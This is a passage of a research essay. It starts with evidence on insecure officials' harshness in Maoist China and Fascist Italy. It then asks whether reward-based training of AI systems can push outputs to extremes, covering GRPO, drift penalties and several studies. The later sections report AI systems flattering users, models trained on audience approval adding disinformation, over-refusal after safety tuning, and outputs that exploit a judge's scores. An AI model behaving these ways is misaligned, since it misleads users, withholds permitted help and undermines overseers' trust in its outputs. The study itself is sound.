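The leaders of neighbouring Jiangsu and Shanghai illustrate Qian's distinction. Jiang Weiqing, the party chief of Jiangsu province, had served under Mao since 1927. When Mao angrily asked whether he would punish the rightists, Jiang called himself the boss of Jiangsu's rightists and suggested that Mao appoint someone else. Mao relented, and Jiangsu labelled a smaller share of its people as rightists than any other province did. Shanghai's leader, Ke Qingshi, had worked underground and had once faced accusations of spying for the Nationalists. He reportedly told a colleague that prosecuting so many people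 did no good, but in public he praised the campaign and denounced writers and artists he had known for decades. Shanghai labelled about 22 people in every 10,000, the highest rate in the country.

If the colleague remembered correctly, Ke was enforcing a measure he privately doubted. But both stories come from memoirs published after the party had cleared almost all the rightists, when nobody wanted to look as if he had been eager to punish them.

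According to statistics that do not depend on memoirs, the former soldiers who ran 15 of the 27 provinces labelled an average of 0.74 people per thousand, and the former agents who ran the other 12 labelled 1.18. Shanghai does not account for this raw gap, since leaving it out would lower the former agents' average only to about 1.08. The gap was still 40 percent after Qian allowed for the leaders' age, education and rank, and for conditions such as party membership and distance from Beijing. But Qian adjusts for about ten factors with only 27 provinces, so a few unusual provinces could change the estimate substantially.

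Qian found the same pattern in 91 cities, including when comparing cities within the same province, so differences between provinces cannot fully explain it. Beijing appointed the party chiefs of these cities directly, so they too had to impress the central leadership.

The most detailed comparison uses the official decisions on 544 prominent rightists, which list the accusations and the punishment. Qian separates forced labour and prison from milder penalties, such as demotion or expulsion from the party. Among rightists facing similar accusations, those in a province or ministry headed by a former agent were about 11 percentage points more likely to be sent to forced labour or prison than those under a former soldier. The Central Committee circulated these decisions internally, so leaders may have punished prominent rightists more strictly than ordinary people, whose punishments attracted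 less attention.

Some leaders had more than one mark against them. The table compares the chance of a harsh punishment under different leaders with the chance under a former soldier with no arrest record.

| Leader's record | Difference in the chance of forced labour or prison |
|---|---|
| Former soldier with an arrest | +2 percentage points |
| Former agent without an arrest | −2 percentage points |
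| Former agent with an arrest | +19 percentage points |

The two small figures are indistinguishable from zero. Qian interprets the large one as support for the theory, because a leader under double suspicion had more to prove. The results also narrow the claim, since underground work by itself seems to have made no difference to the punishments. Bitterness from prison alone doesn't seem to explain the agents' harshness, because former soldiers who had been arrested were not detectably harsher. Among leaders from landlord or other "reactionary" families, punishments were similarly harshest under those who had also worked underground.

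### Ambition and grain in the Great Leap Forward

An official whose loyalty nobody questions may still be harsh because he wants promotion. The Communist Party's highest ranks were the Politburo, then full membership of the Central Committee, then alternate membership. According to *Displays of Loyalty* (Farley 2011), the Politburo had only about twenty members and was very difficult to enter without having helped found the party, joined the Long March or fought as a guerrilla before 1949. Full members therefore had little chance of rising further, but alternate members could still hope to become full members, with much greater privileges and power.

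Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, tested whether this made alternate members more radical during the Great Leap. The excess procurement ratio, their measure of taking too much grain from farmers, was about 3 percent higher in provinces that alternate members governed. They associated this increase with about 1.1 extra deaths per thousand people and concluded that ambition explained the differences between provinces better than ideology or personality.

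These figures are no longer reliable. In 2023 the editors of the *American Political Science Review* warned that *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* might contain errors that undermine its core findings, including miscalculated indicators and inaccurate descriptions of some of the statistical models. The original data are unavailable, so nobody can rerun the analysis. The editors referred readers to two articles from 2014 that discuss the errors, including a critique by Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao.

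The other, *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014), is by one of the original authors. It compares leaders who ranked just above the line between full and alternate membership with those just below it. The two groups should have been similar in most ways, except that only the alternates could still gain full membership. The difference in grain procurement near the line was three times the average difference between all alternate and all full members. This comparison is better than the first, but China had fewer than thirty provinces, so only a handful of their leaders can have ranked close to the line.

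Even if Kung is right, the result concerns ambition more than insecurity, because an alternate member was not necessarily under suspicion. Ambition and insecurity have the same effect in the signalling model because both make trust more valuable.

### How a purge affected the survivors

Fear is easier to study in the aftermath of a purge. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) asked whether the Anti-Rightist Campaign frightened surviving county officials into taking too much grain during the Great Leap. The 2025 version was a conference draft, and *Comparative Political Studies* published the paper online in February 2026.

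The draft covers 2,062 counties. Official local histories give the number of people purged in 1,389 of them, an average of 180 per county. In the 83 counties whose histories list the victims' occupations, an average of 60 percent of the victims were government officials, so the officials who remained had good reason to worry. He and Wu classified a county as taking too much grain if it left less than 165 kilograms per person for the year. That was the state's ration for city adults who did little physical work, and farmers needed more.

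They then found that over-extraction increased more after 1957 in counties with more purge victims, although these counties had followed much the same course as the others before the purge. By their estimate, a county with 226 victims was 11 percentage points more likely than one with 55 to take too much grain in a given year of the Great Leap.

By this estimate, among 100 counties with 226 victims each, about 11 more would take too much grain than among 100 otherwise similar counties with 55 victims each. That difference is substantial, since on average roughly 50 in 100 counties took too much during the Great Leap. Each doubling of the number of victims adds between 5 and 6 counties in 100.

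The effect on deaths was smaller. The same increase in purge victims is associated with a rise in the death rate from 26 to 28 per thousand in a famine year. In an average county of about 280,000 people, that would be about 560 more deaths. This effect may help explain why some counties suffered more than others, but not why there was a famine.

He and Wu checked whether the relationship arose because the same zealous officials had carried out both campaigns. They looked only at counties where a new party secretary had taken over after the purge, and the relationship persisted. They also found that two campaigns of the early 1950s, against counter-revolutionaries and against corruption, were not similarly linked to the famine. This suggests that the Anti-Rightist Campaign mattered because it had punished people for criticising agricultural policy, rather than because some counties were always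 more violent.

Another of their tests compares nearby counties on either side of a civil war front line. Counties that the Communists captured only at the end of the war had about twice as many purge victims in 1957 as neighbouring counties captured earlier, and about 22 percent higher death rates in 1960. The late-captured counties had left farmers with more grain than their neighbours did before the purge, but with less soon afterwards. But late capture may have affected officials in other ways, since these counties probably had more former Nationalist administrators and had spent less time under Communist rule.

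The weakest point is that a purge also changes who holds office. If loyal newcomers replaced critics, they might have taken more grain out of conviction. He and Wu acknowledge that they cannot measure the two effects separately with their data. They think replacement mattered less, because victims averaged less than 8 percent of a county's party membership and the purge did not increase the turnover of party secretaries. This is a reasonable argument, but the purge could have removed the officials most likely to object to the grain quotas, even if they were few.

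### Loyalists with less to prove

The signalling account also predicts that officials with secure reputations can safely be lenient, as Jiang was in Jiangsu. In *Feather-Handed Fascists*, Grau-Vilalta, Vicari and Xamo (2025) tested this on the prefects who represented Mussolini's government in the Italian provinces. They collected the biographies of 414 prefects and matched them with political police records on 51,000 people.

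Prefects who had joined the Fascist party early opened six or seven fewer police files a year than other prefects, when the average was about 31. The comparison is between prefects who served in the same province and adjusts for nationwide changes, so it does not depend on some provinces having more opponents than others. It would still be misleading if the government had sent early members to provinces where opposition was about to decline.

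Grau-Vilalta and colleagues think the early members opened fewer files because the regime already considered them loyal. They expected an extra file to help an early member's job security less than another prefect's, but a further test found that it helped several times more. They then suggested that early members needed fewer files to be equally secure. This may be true, but they proposed it to explain a result they hadn't expected. They also found evidence for a different explanation, that early members' reputation for harshness drove opponents into hiding. In that case, these prefects opened fewer files because they had fewer people to investigate, not because they were more lenient.

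Zhaotian Luo and Alexei Zakharov reach a similar conclusion in *Repression with Reputation Concerns* (2025). As Grau-Vilalta and colleagues summarise it, officials whose loyalty is credible repress less and focus their repression less on the groups most likely to oppose the regime. An official under suspicion does better to target a group that the dictator can recognise, such as an ethnic minority, because the dictator can then see whom the official has repressed.

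The Italian records fit this prediction. Nearly all the difference between early members and other prefects came from files on people in low-skilled jobs, whom the researchers treat as the regime's likely opponents. But ordinary policing could produce the same result if these people were more active in the opposition and kept quieter when an early member took office. Opening a file is also mild compared with imposing a death sentence, and an official willing to open files for his career might refuse to sentence people to death.

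### Harder places, different orders, stronger beliefs

In these studies, suspect officials may have differed from others in more than their standing. They might, for example, have been harsher because they governed places with more opponents. Qian finds little sign of this in 1957. Former agents were no more likely than former soldiers to run heavily urban provinces, where most of the critics lived, and they more often ran provinces where the party had been established longer and presumably had more support.

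The orders they received may still have affected them differently. Beijing told local leaders to look closely at the pasts of officials with underground experience. A chief who had worked underground probably had more such officials around him, so the same instruction would have given him more suspects. In the county study, He and Wu control for several characteristics of the provincial party chief. But if a chief pushed both campaigns especially hard, his counties could have had more purge victims and lost more grain even if no official feared for himself.

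A ruler may also start a campaign because he doubts his officials. Qian shows why with a formal model in which a ruler faces a rival who may be weak or strong. A weak rival can never win, so he never challenges the ruler. Suppose that weak and strong rivals are equally likely, and that a ruler facing a strong one survives 80 percent of the time with an official's help and 40 percent without it. Helping carries a burden of 2 and earns the official 5 if the ruler survives. Holding back earns him 5 if the rival wins, after subtracting the burden of disloyalty.

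| Situation | Expected gain from helping | Expected gain from holding back | Official's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival challenges the ruler | 2 | 3 | Holds back |
| The ruler attacks first | 2.5 | 1.5 | Helps |

When a rival challenges the ruler, the official learns that the rival is strong and prefers to wait and see who wins. If the ruler attacks first, the official cannot tell whether the rival is dangerous, so joining in is safer. A ruler who distrusts his subordinates therefore gains more from involving them in repression early. If Mao did this in 1957, some of the former agents' severity was his doing. The model does not explain why distrusted officials would be harsher than trusted ones, because the reward in it doesn't depend on how loyal the ruler thinks an official is. Qian relies on historical evidence for that part of the argument.

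The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that the former agents acted harshly out of conviction. Mao preferred former soldiers as provincial party chiefs, so an agent who reached that position may have been unusually zealous to begin with. Ke's private doubts count against this, but he was only one of twelve. The former agents were also better educated and more often came from privileged families. Nobody recorded what they privately believed about the rightists. Comparing the same officials before and after they came under suspicion would be more convincing, as historians can do with Postyshev.

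### Differences between officials and rising demands

Insecure officials can be harsher than secure ones without causing a purity spiral. Suppose that in every campaign former soldiers label 7 people in 10,000 and former agents label 12. The agents signal their loyalty each time, but the numbers never rise. In a spiral, Beijing would come to expect at least 12 from everyone, including the soldiers, and the agents would have to label perhaps 17 to stand out again.

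None of these studies tests whether that happened. Qian compares leaders during a single campaign, and the Italian study measures average differences between prefects. He and Wu come closest by connecting a purge in one campaign with behaviour in the next. Combined with Qian's results, their findings suggest that distrusted leaders purged more people and that the frightened survivors then took more grain. But neither study follows the same officials through both campaigns, and two campaigns are too few to show whether the demands would have kept rising.

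Grain reports during the Great Leap could have driven such a process, because officials competed to announce extraordinary harvests and each exaggeration raised the amount they had to deliver. The state took 80 to 90 percent of the surplus, which it calculated from reported output. Suppose a county harvests 100 units of grain and its people need 70. If officials report the harvest honestly, the surplus is 30, and at 80 percent the county delivers 24 and keeps 76. If they report 130, the surplus appears to be 60, and the county delivers 48 and keeps only 52.

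Nationally, the state took 40 percent more grain in 1959 than in 1957, although the harvest had fallen by 13 percent. The famine worsened even though officials exaggerated output less, by 59 percent in 1959 compared with 88 percent in 1958.

All these officials also answered to a superior who could change what he rewarded. Kung suggests that Mao promoted some lower-ranked radicals shortly before the Great Leap to spur on less motivated colleagues. If so, the standard rose because the leader raised it, not because rivals were outdoing one another. The studies are therefore better evidence about Soviet officials asking Moscow for higher limits than about Jacobins or Red Guards, who also had to satisfy their equals.

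Researchers could test for escalation directly using the grain reports that He and Wu collected from the party newspaper, People's Daily. The reports contain 1,888 high-yield claims covering 865 counties. He and Wu found that counties with more purge victims were slightly more likely to publish a claim, though the evidence for this is fairly weak. Because the reports are dated, researchers could check whether each county tried to beat its neighbours' latest record, and whether officials with more to fear beat it by more.

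## Whether training an AI system can reward commitment in the same way

Mao's provincial leaders adjusted their severity to what they thought he would reward. AI developers use reward deliberately. A system produces answers, a judge scores them, and training makes the system more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well. If the judge scores answers higher when they look more committed to a value, such as avoiding harm, repeated training might push the answers to an extreme that nobody wanted.

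### How a score changes a system

Chatbots run on language models, which generate text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Billions of adjustable numbers determine those probabilities. Developers change the numbers by gradient descent. A program calculates which tiny change to each number would most improve the model's results, makes all the changes at once, and repeats this thousands of times. In the later stages of training, the program calculates changes that would increase the reward, a score used to make some outputs more likely and others less.

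The judge that scores answers can be a person, a model or a rule. People are too slow to score millions of answers, so developers often train a second model to imitate them. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. Developers collect several answers to each question and ask people which they prefer. They train a judge to predict those preferences, then train the language model to produce answers that the judge scores highly. In mathematics and programming, a rule can replace the learned judge by checking the final answer or running the code.

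A rule that checks a sum can't reward zeal, because no answer can be more than correct. A learned judge is less precise. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that such a judge is only a stand-in for what people want, and that training can find outputs that exploit its mistakes. The people it imitates also disagree. In two projects the paper cites, raters agreed on only 68 percent of comparisons in one and 72 percent in the other.

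Training could create a preference for excess by accident. Suppose raters compare answers that range from 1 to 4 on a scale of caution, and always prefer the more cautious one. A model trained on these comparisons to score answers may score an answer at 10 above one at 4, although no rater saw a 10 and most would find it ridiculous.

### Extreme solutions without rivals

Before modern chatbots existed, AI theorists called such results edge instantiation, which means satisfying a stated goal by an extreme case that its author did not intend. In *Edge instantiation*, a wiki page last edited in 2016, the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treats it as one form of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation.

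Yudkowsky's first example is Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AI systems the goal of making people smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling faces. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently powerful system would fill space with microscopic smiley faces, because the smaller each one is, the more of them will fit. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general explanation that maximising one thing tends to push whatever the goal leaves out, in this case the size of the faces, to an extreme.

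Edge instantiation can happen without rivals or a rising standard, because a single system with a fixed goal can reach the extreme if it searches widely enough. An AI system becoming extreme in training would therefore not by itself be evidence of outbidding.

### Matching the parts

The comparison with a revolutionary faction works part by part:

| In a faction | In training |
|---|---|
| Bids, such as speeches, denunciations and requests for higher limits | Outputs |
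| The audience | The judge |
| Trust, office or safety | Reward |
| Commitment, which the audience cannot observe | The system's values, if it has any, which the judge cannot observe |

Training can push outputs to extremes in this way only if the score keeps rising with displayed commitment, even when it is excessive. Suppose a user asks how to sharpen a kitchen knife. One answer explains how, and a second explains how and adds a safety warning. A third refuses because knives are dangerous, and a fourth refuses and urges the user to get rid of his knives. A judge that scores only harmlessness might rank the fourth answer highest, while one that also scores usefulness would probably choose the second.

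The same could happen with other values. If a judge scores only how pleased the user is, the highest-scoring answer may be shameless flattery. If a campaign group trains a chatbot with a judge that scores only support for the group's cause, even reasonable concessions to the other side lower the score.

A ceiling on the score helps, but Yudkowsky doubts it is enough. He imagines a system that must fill a cauldron and gets full marks for four buckets of water, with no extra credit for more. It could still flood the workshop, because pouring more water raises the chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. An unpredictable judge could have a similar effect in training. If an answer with just enough caution sometimes fails, a more cautious one earns a higher score on average.

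Forbidding one extreme can also lead to another. When the designers in Yudkowsky's example limit the system to moving 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to carry the water. Tiberius had the same difficulty when he banned certain honours in the Roman senate. Yudkowsky was writing about systems much more capable than any that existed at the time, and he considers the problem far less severe in weaker ones.

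### Scoring answers against their group

Group relative policy optimization, a popular training method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, appears to have outbidding built in. The model generates several answers to the same question, and the method compares each answer's score with the group's average. Answers that score above the average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely.

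Suppose the reward equals the caution an answer displays, and four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The average is 2.5, so the answer at 4 is 1.5 above it. After some training, the answers score 4, 5, 6 and 7. An answer at 4 is now 1.5 below the average of 5.5, so training makes it less likely. Amar was in much the same position when Hébert accused him of softness.

The resemblance is misleading because subtracting the average does not change the expected direction of learning, as Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. The probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1, so adding or subtracting the same reward for every output cannot make them all more likely or all less likely, and the effects cancel on average.

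A system with only two answers shows how. The strict answer earns 3 and the mild one earns 1, and each has a probability of 0.5. One adjustable number shifts probability from the mild answer to the strict one. Each answer's contribution to the push towards strictness is its probability, times its reward after the subtraction, times 0.5 for the strict answer or −0.5 for the mild one. (These last figures are the rates at which the number changes the logarithm of each probability.)

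| Amount subtracted from each reward | Contribution of the strict answer | Contribution of the mild answer | Total push towards strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 (the average) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 100 | −24.25 | 24.75 | 0.5 |

Developers subtract the average because this makes learning steadier from one sample to the next. The push towards strictness comes entirely from the judge, which gives the strict answer 3 and the mild one 1. If both answers earned 3, the total would be zero whatever the developers subtracted. As Mishra and colleagues note, a question contributes nothing to learning once all the answers to it earn the same reward. If a judge's score stops rising at 8, the push disappears when every answer has reached 8. A faction has no such stopping point, because each time it expels its mildest member, another member becomes the mildest.

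In practice, the average comes from a handful of answers, including the one being scored. In a group of four, this shrinks the expected push by a quarter but leaves its direction unchanged. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) argues that this kind of comparison gives a biased estimate of how good an answer is. But subtracting the same number from every score in a group cannot change which answer ranks highest.

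Dividing the scores by their spread, which is also part of the method, matters more. *GradAlign* (2026) shows that this can change the direction of learning when rewards take more than two values, using three equally likely outputs sampled two at a time. If the outputs earn 0, 1 and 10, training without the division makes the middle one less likely, because 1 is well below the average of 3.7. With the division, the higher-scoring output in a pair gets the same credit whether it leads by 1 or by 10. The middle output scores above one of the others and below the other, so on average training makes it neither more nor less likely. A judge's slight preference for excess could therefore count as much as a strong one, though the judge must still have that preference.

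The standard rises only if the judge changes. Suppose a judge passes any answer with a caution score above 2.5. Once every answer passes, the system has nothing more to learn from the judge. If the developers then retrain the judge on the system's latest outputs so that it passes only answers above the new average, about half of them fail and caution starts rising again. Repeated every month, this would be a purity spiral in the full sense, because each month's typical answer would be inadequate the next month.

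Retraining the judge can also have the opposite effect. If raters find the latest answers preachy and choose the milder ones, the new judge will make the system less cautious. The result depends on whether raters still prefer more caution when the answers are already very cautious.

### How far a drift penalty lets the average move

Developers often limit training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two probability distributions differ. Korbak and colleagues explain that without a penalty, the best-scoring system would produce only its highest-scoring output, even if the judge were perfect.

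Training with the penalty ideally gives each output *x* a new probability proportional to *p*(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/*b*), where *p*(*x*) is its probability under the starting model, *r*(*x*) is its reward, and *b* is the weight of the penalty. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof. High-reward outputs become more common, but one that was extremely rare at the start needs a very large reward to become common.

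Suppose the starting model's displays of commitment follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the reward equals the display. The formula then gives another normal distribution with the same variance and a higher average. Raising the average by *m* adds *m* to the expected reward and produces a drift of *m*²/2. The net gain, *m* − *bm*²/2, is largest when *m* equals 1/*b*.

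With a penalty weight of 0.5, moving the average by 1 gives a net gain of 0.75, moving it by 2 gives 1, and moving it by 3 gives 0.75 again. The average therefore settles at 2, which about one in 44 of the starting model's outputs would reach. With a weight of 0.1, it settles at 10. Fewer than one in a billion trillion of the original outputs would be that extreme, and the judge can score only what the system produces, so training could get there only in stages.

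Real displays need not follow a bell curve, but the example matches a 2022 experimental finding, cited by Korbak and colleagues, that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the drift. In the example, the drift is half the square of the gain in reward, so the gain is also proportional to the square root of the drift.

The shape of the judge's scale also affects the average display, especially when the penalty is weak. The table gives this average for three judges. The last judge scores a display of 3 highest and subtracts the square of the distance above or below 3.

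| Judge's score | Average display, penalty weight 0.5 | Average display, penalty weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising with the display | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Rises up to 3, then stays level | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Highest at 3, lower on either side | 2.4 | 2.9 |

A weak penalty for drift leads to extreme results only with the first judge. With the other two, the result stays close to 3 however weak the developers make the penalty.

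The penalty works much like the burden of making a harsh demand in a faction. The scale of the rewards corresponds to fear, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving *b*. But harsh measures in a faction can add to the fear, whereas the scale of the rewards in training stays the same as outputs become more extreme, unless developers change it.

The limit also depends on measuring drift from the same starting point. If developers train the system again and measure drift from the previous round's version, the average moves by another 1/*b*. Five rounds at a weight of 0.5 would move the average to 10, as far as a single round at 0.1.

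Developers can also stop training once the system has drifted a certain distance. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicitly penalizing drift often changes little compared with stopping early. For the same amount of drift, the penalty led to higher scores from the judge, but the outputs were no better by the standard the judge was supposed to represent.

### What a faction has that training lacks

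Training involves no threat like the guillotine. A low score changes the system's parameters, and there is no good reason to think the system fears this the way an official feared arrest.

Factions also become harsher when moderates leave or are expelled, and those moderates can seldom be brought back. Training similarly makes mild answers rarer, but further training can make them common again if the developers change the judge. The competing answers also come from the same system, so unlike rival members of a faction, they have no careers to protect.

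Developers can redesign the judge, too. If they find that it gives full marks to pointless refusals, they can add a score for usefulness or have raters mark down excessive strictness. Nobody in Paris in 1793 could change the crowds or the clubs in this way, and a Jacobin who called for moderation risked being accused himself. Fear of accusation cannot make a scoring model stricter, though its designers may have their own reasons to avoid looking lax.

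A harsh demand was evidence of a revolutionary's loyalty only if it was harder for a doubter to make than for a believer. An AI system makes no comparable sacrifice when it gives a zealous answer, and training that rewards zealous answers causes the system to give them. A judge can therefore learn little from such an answer about what the system was like before training.

Not all of these differences make AI systems safer. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems are not constrained by the social norms and institutions that people live under. An official might hesitate to denounce a colleague because of friendship, shame or the risk of revenge. A system in training has none of these reasons to hold back, so if a judge rewards excess, only the drift penalty and the developers' attention can limit it.

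### Values or displays

A judge sees only outputs, so the score alone cannot favour a system that values caution above everything else over one that produces cautious text only when a judge is likely to score it. One of them may still be easier to reach by gradient descent. The score and the gradient are both calculated from outputs, and would be the same whether or not the system had any values.

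Training can even spread displays that the judge does not reward. Mishra and colleagues show that the group method gives every word in an answer equal credit. If an answer succeeds because of one correct step, training also reinforces its introduction and filler. Over many answers, the credit given to phrases that make no difference should roughly cancel out. But solemn statements of principle could become more common if they tend to appear in good answers.

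Researchers also disagree about what a trained language model is. Korbak and colleagues argue that training with a drift penalty is better understood as updating the starting model on new evidence than as teaching it to pursue reward. The trained model still generates varied text, but the probabilities of different outputs have changed. Yudkowsky's argument, by contrast, concerns a system that searches through possible actions for the one that best achieves its goal.

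If Korbak and colleagues are right, a judge that rewards zeal will produce zealous text, and how extreme the text is will depend on the penalty and the judge's scale. If training instead produces a system that searches for ways to promote a value, its behaviour could become far more extreme after training ends. Yudkowsky points out that such a system may look normal while it has only ordinary options, then choose something bizarre when it gains new ones.

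A direct test would compare how a system behaves when a judge is scoring it with how it behaves when no judge is, much as historians can compare open votes with secret ballots.

### What human zealots show

People learn many of their values from experience, including praise and punishment. Researchers therefore look to people for clues about what training might do to an AI system, but they draw opposite conclusions.

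The pessimists emphasise that learned values can take over. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that most people are satisficers, who compromise and settle for what is good enough, while fanatics are more likely to maximise by any means necessary. It cites the Terror and the Cultural Revolution as examples of purity spirals, and speculates that a spiral could continue after a movement had defeated all its enemies, because members could keep widening the definition of an enemy. More reflection might not help, since fanatics may believe that better versions of themselves would be more devout. Moral desires also seem harder to satisfy than selfish ones, which is a reason to worry about a judge that rewards devotion to a principle.

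Quintin Pope and Alex Turner are more optimistic. They developed shard theory, which studies how people form values to understand how AI systems might. Pope discussed this approach on the podcast AXRP (2023). In their account, a person acquires many values, each influencing him in particular situations. Someone who cares about honesty also cares about his friends, his work and his sleep, and these limit how far he will go for honesty. Most people who believe in a cause never become fanatics, and some come to care about animals that have no power over them.

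If this account is right, a judge that rewards several things is less likely to produce an extreme system than a judge that rewards a single value. This agrees with Haynes's account, in which a purity spiral starts from a single value.

The share of humans who are zealots is uncertain. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey in six countries that asked whether, if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. Between 11 and 14 percent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan agreed and gave consistent answers to two related questions, as did 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The samples were not representative, and many people contradict themselves when answering such abstract questions, so the true figures could be much lower. Even so, the minority may not be tiny, and the optimists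 need to explain why it exists.

Shard theorists also need to show that moderate values are good enough. *Pessimistic Shard Theory* accepts most of their account of how values form but points out that otherwise caring people have become complicit in genocide out of a sense of community. Yudkowsky's point about new options also applies, since most people never have the power to impose their values on everyone else and may be moderate partly for that reason.

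The revolutionary cases support the pessimists less than they first appear to, because much of the extreme behaviour did not require extreme values. Some of the fiercest denouncers in the Moscow factories were trying to hide that their own relatives had been arrested, Ke Qingshi reportedly had private doubts, and Soviet regional officials stopped competing once Moscow stopped rewarding them for it.

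Ke's doubts, if he had them, did not protect the people he labelled as rightists, however. An AI system could likewise keep its original moderate values and still produce extreme outputs, as long as its judge kept scoring those outputs highest.

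## What experiments with AI systems show so far

Researchers have begun to test whether an audience's approval is enough to make an AI system's outputs more extreme. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to write campaign statements, sales pitches and social media posts that simulated audiences would prefer. The trained models won over more of their audience and usually made more false or inflammatory claims.

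### Training for votes, sales and attention

El and Zou used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the election task, a model read the biography of a candidate for Congress and wrote two campaign statements. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then played twenty voters with different life stories, who each commented on the statements and picked one. The researchers discarded the less popular statement and trained the model to write more like the other. They trained on 1,024 candidates in a single pass and tested the model on 1,024 others. In another version, the model also learned to predict the voters' comments.

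Before training, the model's statement for one candidate described a "powerful defender of our Constitution" without saying who threatened it. After training, its statement had the candidate opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, checked all the statements for disinformation and populist rhetoric. The researchers count populist rhetoric as harmful partly because it divides people into "us" and "them".

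El and Zou summarise the election results as a 4.9 percent gain in vote share, with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. However, the vote gain comes from Llama, while the other two figures come from a version of Qwen whose vote share rose only half as much. The table shows how many percentage points above an even split each trained model scored against its untrained version, and the share of statements that GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

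| Model | Trained on | Vote gain | Disinformation | Populist rhetoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Winning statements | 2.4 | 5.7% → 7.0% | 26.7% → 30.0% |
| Qwen | Winning statements and comments | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Llama | Winning statements | 4.2 | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Llama | Winning statements and comments | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% |

Qwen's 22.3 percent rise in disinformation amounts to about 13 more statements out of 1,024, and its 12.5 percent rise in populism amounts to about 34 more. Llama gained more votes than Qwen with a smaller increase in populism, so populism may not have caused the gains.

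The other tasks gave mixed results. On social media, Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled in one version of the training, from about 17 posts to 49, but Llama's fell by more than a quarter. In the sales task, Qwen misrepresented products more often after training but did not sell noticeably more. Because El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones, some of these changes could be side effects of the training itself. Training another model on the losing messages would show how much the audience's choices contributed. Still, harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons despite instructions to stay truthful, so the overall increase is probably real.

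The simulated voters could not look anything up, whereas real people can sometimes recognise a made-up claim and punish it. The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they replaced the life stories with basic facts such as age, education and income, populism and misleading sales pitches still increased, by averages of 19 and 18 percent respectively, but election disinformation did not change on average. The researchers checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 percent), but they did not show the campaign statements to real voters.

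The experiment resembles competition between parties more than rivalry inside a faction. The voters chose the statement they liked better and were not asked which candidate was more committed to a cause. They also stayed the same throughout, and the model went through only one round of training. The results can therefore show a push in one direction, but not a standard that rises as candidates meet it.

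### When real users are the judge

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Because several things changed at once, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of users' approval. It does illustrate how quickly a developer can drop a reward that encourages excess if someone notices the problem.

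A chatbot's flattery may also change the people who rate its answers. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which uncritical agreement from a chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme. If those people then rate the chatbot's answers, they may want stronger agreement than they did at first. Training on their ratings would make the chatbot agree more strongly, and the level of agreement they expect would rise without anyone intending it. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require following the same users and the same chatbot through several rounds of training.

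Training can also make a model too cautious. Bianchi and colleagues reported in 2023 that a few hundred examples of safe behaviour made a model much safer, but that too many made it refuse harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones. The model was imitating examples, not competing for a score, so excessive refusal can arise without rivalry.

An output's score can also keep rising after its quality has begun to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton first measured this systematically in 2022. They trained models against one judge and checked them with another that stood in for human opinion. The first judge's scores kept rising, while the second judge's scores rose and then fell. Neither judge changed during training, so this kind of excess can occur even when the judge is fixed.

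A penalty for drifting from the starting model might limit such effects. El and Zou trained without one, but cite work by Kaczér and colleagues in which such a penalty reduced harmful behaviour and also made the model perform worse. A developer competing for customers may therefore be reluctant to use a strong penalty.

### A persona and an influencer

An AI system's stated views can also become more extreme during a conversation, without further training. Seckin and colleagues had one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, play both sides of many conversations. On one side, it played 3,309 personas, each with the age, job, religion and politics of a real respondent to the 2024 General Social Survey, an American opinion survey. On the other, it played an influencer instructed to make the persona's view more extreme over thirty turns.

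Some influencers targeted a belief that mattered to the persona, such as that time outdoors improves well-being, while others targeted one it cared little about, such as that violets are more appealing than roses. Every five turns, the researchers asked the persona how important the belief was and how warmly it felt towards the belief's supporters and opponents. They also asked how much money and time it would give, and whether it would join a protest that might turn violent or go to war for the belief. In control conversations, the influencer discussed the same belief neutrally.

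The personas became more extreme than the controls on all six measures, and the effect was larger for beliefs that already mattered to them. The researchers also tried tactics such as flattery, emotional support and made-up evidence. Criticising the belief's opponents led the personas to commit the most time and to be the most accepting of violence, but no tactic was the most effective on every measure.

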